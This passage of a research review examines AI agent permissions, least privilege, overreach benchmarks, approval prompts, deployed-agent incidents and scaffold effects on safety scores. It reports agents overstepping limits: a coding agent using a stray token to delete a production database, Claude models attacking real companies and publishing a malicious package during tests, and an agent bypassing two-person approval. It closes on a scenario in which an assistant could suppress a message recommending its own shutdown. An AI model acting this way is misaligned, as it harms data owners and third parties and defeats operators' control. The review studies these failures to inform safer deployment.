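Compaction has no effect until the history is long enough to trigger it. As with the stopping rules and time limits described earlier, its average effect is the share of runs that trigger it multiplied by the change in the failure rate among those runs. Suppose compaction raises the failure rate from 5% to 15% in the runs where it occurs. With the same model and scaffold, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.2% if 2% of runs trigger compaction, and to 13% if 80% do. Wang and colleagues capped the input in MH-Lab for this reason. Long tasks are usually harder even without compaction, so an analyst should estimate the change in the failure rate by comparing the same tasks with and without it.

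Agents compact their history several times in very long runs. In Slipstream's coding tests, the judge rejected 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries. If 7% of summaries are faulty and the faults are independent, a run with ten compactions has a 52% chance of including at least one faulty summary. In a related result, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) report in *RECAP* that training a model to act after a summary as it would have with the full history helped more with a 16,000-token window than with a 32,000-token one.

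Tests on short tasks can miss the problem. Yue's agent had worked for weeks in a small test inbox, where compaction may never have occurred. An operator could trigger compaction earlier so that it happens in short tests, but these would probably underestimate the loss of instructions in long tasks. In one set of histories used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of constraints survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens one of the better summarizers kept only 36%.

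## Experiments on permissions

In the compaction experiments, agents broke rules that had dropped out of their history. Permission limits don't depend on what that history contains.

### How an agent comes to hold permissions

An agent's permissions usually come from a combination of four sources. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what other systems will let the agent do. A user lends the agent their own credentials, or an administrator gives it a separate account. The tool list determines which operations the model can request. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, limits the files, websites and system settings that the agent's commands can reach. Approval prompts let a person allow or refuse actions one at a time.

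Credentials often cover far more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the token's owner can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The operator must either grant permissions that are too broad for most tasks or have someone keep extending narrower ones.

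### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the permissions the job requires. It can apply at several levels, shown here for the task of summarizing issues.

| Level | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tool | The agent has only the two tools that read issues |
| Call | A program checks before each call that the task still requires it |
| Argument | The repository named in the call must be the one the user chose |
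| Data | Text from an issue cannot determine where the agent sends information |
| Delegation | A helper agent receives no more permissions than the agent that started it |

*AGENTCAP* (2026) combines several of these levels in a system that checks each proposed call, its arguments and the origin of the data in them. In a review of such systems, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue that systems should decide whether to allow a call when the agent makes it. A valid credential identifies the agent but doesn't establish that the user wanted the particular action.

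Some tasks have more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. Microsoft's own privilege scale gives the same level to one set that allows 11 operations and another that allows 355.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

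An agent may choose a broad tool even when a narrower one is available. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated tasks, each offering six tools, any of which could do the job. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three of the tools use the normal personnel process, and the other three have much broader authority, such as direct access to the employee database. The first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks without first trying all three narrow ones.

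*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with eight models and added a label to each tool description. The label classed the tool as read, write or administer and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. In another condition, the prompt also included an instruction to prefer tools with minimal permissions and to retry at the same level before moving up. The table gives the share of tasks in which agents used a broad tool early (before trying every narrow one) and the share in which they used a broad tool at any point.

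| Model | Early: no labels | Early: labels | Early: labels and instruction | Any point: no labels | Any point: labels | Any point: labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
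| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

Labels cut early use by half to about two thirds for four of the five larger models. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost none to begin with. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, Parkinson and colleagues ran the test with labels that gave each tool's typical response time. These response-time labels did not significantly reduce early use for any model and significantly increased it for two.

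On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of broad tools. Agents tried all three narrow tools, got three errors and then used a broad one. For DeepSeek, labels cut the odds of early use by a factor of 3.8 but multiplied the odds of using a broad tool at some point by 1.5. Some of this later use is easier to defend, since an agent can't know that a second attempt will succeed. Adding the instruction prevented more of it. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51% of tasks without any broad tool, compared with 19% with neither.

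Tool faults caused most of the overreach by the two smaller Qwen models. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8% of tasks and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6%. Faults multiplied the odds of using one by about 15 and 27 respectively, even counting only early use. Faults did not change Llama's rate. Llama's low rates with labels are misleading, since it completed only 45% of tasks with labels, down from 82% without them, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Claude usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 20% of tasks without labels. The instruction alone raised this to 32%.

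Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not prevent this kind of overreach. Yang, Bu and colleagues found that such training raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful tasks from 22% to 86%, but its early use of broad tools also rose, from 50% to 61%.

### Different benchmarks, different rates

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, produced much higher rates for some of the same models. It tested ten models on email, shopping and file tasks. The models first had to choose a skill, a written guide to one kind of task that includes its limits. They did not choose a narrow enough skill in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. In a separate test, the models received the right skill and had to choose tools, and 43.8% to 61.2% of their selections went beyond the minimum. When a broader tool was more convenient, for example because it needed fewer inputs, 75.0% to 97.8% of attempts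 failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 56.0% of the FORTIS tool selections, but in only 1.5% of tasks in the experiment on labels. This is probably partly because many of the broad tools in the labels experiment had obvious warning signs, such as "admin" or "override" in their names, whereas those in FORTIS looked like convenient alternatives. FORTIS also defines overreach more strictly, counting any tool outside the minimum set, even if it is no more powerful than the others. The models only listed the tools they would use and never ran them.

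Rates can differ widely even on the same tasks. Llama-3.1-8B used broad tools early in 55.9% of tasks in the original experiment and 12.9% in the repeat, where the tool order and the way the researchers ran the model were different. A risk analyst could not rely on a model's published rate of overreach with much confidence.

Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice and that a program outside the model should enforce them. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorization, supports enforcement for any denial a program can check. It also found that models fail on requests the user was entitled to make, which enforcement can't fix.

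### Permissions computed for each task

An operator could avoid broad standing permissions by working out what each task needs before the agent starts. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* on 600 task descriptions from an invented company. Classifiers predicted from each description which of 15 permissions the task required. The table shows the results on 100 tasks that the classifiers had not been trained on.

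| Classifier | Tasks missing a necessary permission | Tasks with an unnecessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word statistics | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small trained model | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples | 11% | 42% |

Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a necessary permission and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten grants are correct. No setting of either model met both conditions. Stricter thresholds reduced unnecessary permissions but withheld more necessary ones.

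The classifier still restricted the agent much more than permissions based on an employee's department would. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. Department-based permissions left the agent an average of about 22 points, and a stricter setting of RoBERTa left about 5, of which roughly half a point was unnecessary. Some of this reduction came from withholding permissions that tasks needed. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Noyan argues that this category is too coarse because it doesn't separate sensitive records from ordinary ones.

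A missing permission can stop a task immediately or require a person to step in, while an unnecessary one does no damage unless the agent misuses it. Noyan did not run an agent, so the evaluation doesn't show how often tasks would be interrupted or permissions misused.

### The cost of denied access

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of enforced restrictions on 12 coding agents, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three attempts per task. At the middle level of restriction, agents had an ordinary user account instead of full control of the machine. The strictest level also limited them to approved websites and let them write only to a few folders. The agents were not told about the restrictions and discovered them through errors.

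Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level. The table shows the outcomes for the other 82.

| Restrictions | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary account | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest level | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

The strictest level multiplied the odds of failure by 1.4. Across all 89 tasks, each agent's success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

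Agents rarely gave up early, whereas in the fault experiments they usually reported a denied file as a failure. But Davidovich and colleagues classified failures by how long the run lasted, so an agent that worked for a while and then reported that it could not finish would count as having a wrong solution.

The researchers could predict which tasks would account for most of the drop in success by running each task's reference solution under the strictest restrictions before considering the agents' results. For the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, an odds ratio of 2.0. An operator could make the same check by running known solutions to typical tasks under the planned permissions. The average loss may be smaller in practice, because Terminal-Bench's tasks are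 designed for machines that the agent fully controls.

### Approval prompts

Approval prompts let an operator give an agent broad permissions while a person checks each use. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests may be safe, so high acceptance alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

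A controlled study gives stronger evidence of inattention. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

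Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions that could do damage. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved.

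### Removed failures and changed behavior

A permission setting can affect the risk of a harmful action in two ways:

P(harmful action) = P(agent attempts it) × P(the attempt goes through)

In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. If the agent's credentials cover only the user's own jobs, any attempt to delete someone else's job will fail, whichever model the agent uses. The agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's jobs, but fewer jobs are at risk.

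Suppose an agent attempts a particular dangerous command in 100 of 10,000 tasks. About 86 attempts would go through if users were as attentive as Anthropic's testers, 11 if the classifier performed as it did in the same study, and none if the agent's credentials didn't allow the command. These figures assume the agent makes the same number of attempts in each case.

A restriction can change what an agent tries next. A third of the runs at Davidovich and colleagues' strictest level met at least one denial, and the runs that met a network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials. In the experiment on labels, temporary errors from narrow tools made the smaller Qwen models much more likely to use broad ones. Permission denials might have a similar effect, but that experiment did not test them. An operator who restricts a narrow tool should therefore check which broader tools the agent can still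 reach.

Labels and instructions affect only the first probability, and analysts have to measure their effect for each model. Analysts can often show that an action is impossible by inspecting the agent's credentials and sandbox, without estimating how the model will behave.

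## Incidents in deployed agents and the size of the damage

When an agent's permissions allow a harmful action, the damage depends on the action's blast radius, which is the set of resources the agent can reach through those permissions and whatever depends on those resources. *SoK* (2025), a review of authorization in AI agents, describes a common way to find the blast radius by drawing a graph of permissions and collecting every resource the agent can reach.

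Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its test website. The arrows below lead from each token (a password for programs) to the disks it can delete, and from each disk to what would be lost with it.

- Test token → test disk → test website
- Shared token → test disk → test website
- Shared token → production disk → backups and booking website → customers' reservations

An agent with the test token can destroy at most the test disk and the test website in a single deletion. The same mistake with the shared token can destroy the production disk, the backups, the booking website and the reservations. Storing the backups elsewhere would protect them without changing the agent's permissions.

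*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that an agent's helpers can never have a larger blast radius than the agent itself, provided that each helper receives only a subset of the permissions held by the agent above it. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only permissions passed down this chain. If a helper can read a file that contains another token, that token belongs in the graph too, even if no one meant the helper to use it.

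### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave this account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
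2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk hosted by the cloud company Railway.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one deletion command. The volume held the production database, which disappeared along with its backups. This took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

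A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority, but Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or to one project and environment. He says Crane's token covered the whole account and that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint still has some force, because these limits restrict where a token works but not which operations it can perform. A token for managing production domains might have been able to delete the production database.

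Secondary reports are less reliable on these details. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", but both first-hand accounts describe a token that the agent found itself. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, but Railway also kept offsite disaster backups and used them to recover the database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery.

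### The agent's error and the conditions that made it costly

The agent made at least three errors. It deleted the volume without asking, used a token nobody had given it for the task, and assumed the volume belonged only to staging. The third error is based on the agent's own explanation, which Crane requested afterward. Such explanations are weak evidence, since Anthropic found in the cases below that a model's answers about its actions changed with the wording of the question.

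The agent also had a written rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. As the agent quoted it, the rule covered only commands for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, so deleting a volume violated the rule's intent but not its wording.

Several conditions determined how much these errors cost.

| Condition | Alternative | Likely result of the same error |
|---|---|---|
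| The agent could read the file with the token | Token stored out of the agent's reach | No deletion with that token |
| The token covered the whole account | Token limited to staging | Loss of test data only |
| Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had | Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have undone the deletion |
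| The customer's backups disappeared with the volume | Recent backups that the customer could restore from elsewhere | A much shorter gap in the records |

Hiding the token or narrowing its permissions would have kept the agent away from the production database. A delay or separate backups would not have prevented the deletion but would have greatly reduced the damage. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

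A person can make a similar mistake under the same conditions. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer was trying to repair a database with two conflicting volumes and used the same command to delete the one that held the production data. The customer's forum post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, doesn't mention an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

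### Other irreversible actions

An agent can also do this kind of damage without finding a stray token. Around March 2026, a Railway customer asked the company's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. johanstivenrengifo reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent deleted the database and a disk with about 400 megabytes of production backups, then set up an empty replacement. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. Either the customer approved the deletion, or the safeguard failed or did not yet exist.

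*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from public databases. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was tidying a user's desktop when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. It deleted and recreated an environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

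The severity of an action depends on more than the number of resources it reaches. In another of these cases, an agent exploring a booking system changed only one record, but the change removed a stranger from a waitlist and the agent could not restore the person's place. *SoK* handles such cases by scoring an action on the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of reversal and the extent of the effects, then taking the highest of the three scores. The formula deliberately leaves out how likely the action is.

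### Claude models in real systems during tests

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The instructions did not limit where they could search.

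| Model | Problem during the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed to get malicious code onto its target | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company; in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
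| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company as real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model had accidentally disabled its target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and changed its settings |

Anthropic changed its judgment as it investigated. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it still called the misconfiguration the "proximate cause" but judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

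This judgment rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models at key moments and changed the evidence they saw. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit notice that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. So a false belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain what it did.

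Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns, and in 67% when Anthropic added proof that the business had existed for years. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When the instructions let the research model quit without penalty, it always abandoned the task soon after losing its target. The banner, the note and the option to quit are all text that a scaffold supplies, and they made a large difference to two models that had behaved badly without them.

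The damage required both the configuration and the model, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Without that isolation, however, the outcome depended heavily on the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The odds were about ten times as high for Mythos 5 as for Opus 5. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was right.

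Wang, Zhu and colleagues put more weight on configuration, arguing that the form of a failure depends less on a model's competence than on how much the agent does between points of human involvement and whether anyone can undo the result. But their cases involve different models doing different work, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the configuration. In Anthropic's simulation, models differed greatly even on the same exercise. Failures can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

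The effectiveness of a safeguard also depended on the model. Anthropic estimated that the classifier in its auto mode, an alternative to approval prompts, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the classifier had instructions not to block legitimate capture-the-flag work. Anthropic evaluated its own models and safeguards throughout, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

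### Incident collections and the missing denominator

Systematic collections are better than individual stories for learning which kinds of failure occur. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and identified 695 incidents involving agents. Their definition is broad and includes chatbots, and they classified only 242 incidents as high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead. They also checked a sample of the records their search passed over, and 8.2% of the sample qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents.

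In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, compared with 6 of the 453 others. Summer Yue had time to run to a computer while an agent was deleting emails, but Crane's incident was over in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the databases contain only failures that became public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the main databases take their incidents from news media. Journalists are probably more likely to cover a deleted database than a deletion that someone stopped in time.

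*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of incidents specific to agents. The researchers work for a company that sells agent security products, but they are candid about the limits of their data. The registry has 487 records, including 92 failures without an attacker. In 38 of those, a generative AI system took the action itself.

Among the collected records of generative AI systems that took actions themselves, 8% of those for assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. This comparison can easily mislead, because the difference largely disappears among records that became public in the same way.

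| Type of record | Assistants: harmful / total | Fully autonomous: harmful / total |
|---|---|---|
| Failure without an attacker | 4 / 4 | 13 / 16 |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 / 3 | 17 / 17 |
| Vulnerability or demonstration reported by researchers | 1 / 76 | 2 / 26 |
| All | 7 / 83 (8%) | 32 / 59 (54%) |

Most of the assistant records are researchers' reports of weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. Autonomy may well increase harm, but this comparison can't establish that it does.

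Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because it would leave out the runs without failures. Ninety-two failures in a million runs is about one in 11,000, while 92 in a billion is about one in 11 million. Comparisons between configurations have the same problem. If agents with broad tokens caused 60 incidents and agents with narrow tokens caused 20, broad tokens would look three times as dangerous, but the rates would be equal if the agents with broad tokens had also done three times as many runs. Kumar and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where NASA warns that its voluntary incident reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur.

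The registry lacks the data for even the first half of such a comparison. All 487 records list tool access as unknown, and the sources for 390 of them don't mention whether any safeguard worked. There was also too little information to analyze the agent's authority or whether its actions were reversible.

Anthropic's July review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. It found six runs with unauthorized access among 141,006 in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Yet Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of the simulated runs. The first figure averages over many tests that gave the model no reason to leave its environment, while the second comes from an exercise with no permitted solution. Relating the two would require knowing how often agents face a task with no permitted solution in normal use, which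 Anthropic doesn't know. Operators could estimate this for their own agents if they logged uneventful runs as well as failures.

### Why permissions need a measure of severity

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong disk in one of every 10,000 tasks. If its access token works only on test systems, rebuilding the disk costs $200. If the token also works on production systems, the deletion costs $200,000. The expected loss per task is 2 cents with the narrow token and $20 with the broad one, although the agent makes the mistake equally often.

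An analyst who could adjust only the probability of error would have to multiply it by 1,000 to get the right loss for the broad token. The model would then predict a deletion in one of every ten tasks and overstate the expected loss from errors unrelated to the token, such as a misspelled heading. Least privilege can also make harmful actions less frequent, but a 48-hour delay or a separate backup reduces the loss from deletions without preventing them, which a probability multiplier cannot represent.

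An analyst can estimate much of this severity before deployment from an access graph, but only if the graph reflects what each credential can actually do. Crane believed the PocketOS token was only for managing domains. A graph based on that belief would have omitted the arrow from the token to the production database.

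## Scaffold effects on safety scores and unsanctioned behaviour

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a harmful action. Other parts of the scaffold may affect how often a model attempts one, but task success rates are a poor guide to that. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, includes ordinary versions of its tasks to measure ability. In the Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of these, but attack success rates against them differed by 39 percentage points.

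### Safety benchmarks in four configurations

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a model alone, with one question and one answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the scores change when the same model answers through a scaffold. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

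| Configuration | How the model answers | Safe answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call with the whole question | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | A loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second call reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

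The effects of ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions and multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.6.

The ReAct result provides little evidence about agents with powerful tools, because the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs and none of the tools could access anything outside the prompt.

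The critic's small average effect also hides a larger effect on some BBQ questions. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question, and for the rest the correct answer is that it can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contain the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the others. The critic's prompt instructed it to look for bias, which apparently made models less likely to name anyone.

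A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the review instructions. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points, while similarly aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by up to 19 points.

### How the answer options went missing

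Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce removed the answer options partway through. Suppose a passage mentions an older and a younger employee, and the question is which of them forgot a password. The options are the two employees and "not enough information". The model might split this into two questions: what the passage reveals about each employee, and which of them is more likely to forget a password. The call that answers the second question is prompted to guess and isn't given the "not enough information" option. The final call then receives that guess along with the original question and options.

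Gringras recorded the text of each call in 150 map-reduce runs. The answer options appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most 5 inputs at any of the three positions where the model answered a part. On BBQ passages that don't contain the answer, DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

Gringras tested the explanation by putting the answer options back into every partial question, with a note to consider them. The table shows the share of safe answers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

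| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |

The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. In a smaller test of DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, accuracy fell by 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but by 4 with a LangChain version that included the original question in every call.

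Gringras concludes that the 7.3-point drop is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through map-reduce, but that it is not straightforward evidence that the models became less safe. A question's format can change the score even without a scaffold. When five models answered matched questions in both formats, 33.7% of their multiple-choice answers on sycophancy were safe, compared with 53.3% of their open-ended answers. Open-ended answers also scored about 5 points higher on BBQ and 6 on TruthfulQA, although a different scoring method may account for some of this.

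These format effects go in the opposite direction from the map-reduce losses on BBQ and TruthfulQA, so open-ended answering alone is unlikely to have caused those losses. They more likely came from splitting the question and then forcing the partial answers into a choice. TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell by 19.3 points, accounts for most of the pooled drop, so much of the measured loss of "safety" consists of wrong answers to factual questions.

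### Opposite changes on the same questions

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but its effect differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, which doubled its odds of giving a sycophantic answer. Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, which cut its odds by more than two thirds.

One possible reason is that Opus carried more of the user's description into the partial questions than Llama did. The user's politics, values or opinions appeared in 50% of Opus's sets of partial questions and 26% of Llama's. When they appeared in Opus's sets, 19% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46% when they didn't. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the questions that prompt such mentions may be harder anyway.

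Opus 4.6 was also the main model that Gringras used to build the test software. Leaving it out of the analysis reduces the pooled map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, which is still clearly different from zero.

### Rules and attacks in agents with tools

Experiments closer to real deployments also suggest that the effect depends on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases involving banking conduct rules. Averaged over the models, the share of correct decisions varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% between scaffolds. Qwen3.8-flash-next, however, was correct in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work, the highest of the four models, and in 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy, the lowest. The scaffold had no significant effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The difference between models in the scaffold's effect fell just short of significance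 (p = 0.07).

*HarnessRisk* (2026) tested attacks on agents through their configuration, tools and other parts of the scaffold. For the same model, attacks succeeded more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. Agents often completed their task while doing something unsafe, so an operator who checked only task completion would have missed those cases. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some scaffolds for scientific work made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others made little difference or had the opposite effect.

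In *V³AST-Bench*, the scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Weaker models often did harm on a given task in every scaffold, while stronger models might do harm in one scaffold but not in another. As with task success, a scaffold probably matters most when a model is neither almost certain to do harm nor almost certain to avoid it.

### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

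In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 conditions independently instead of swapping whole scaffolds. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could take an unsanctioned action, meaning one that violates norms or human intentions. In one, an assistant selects important messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down.

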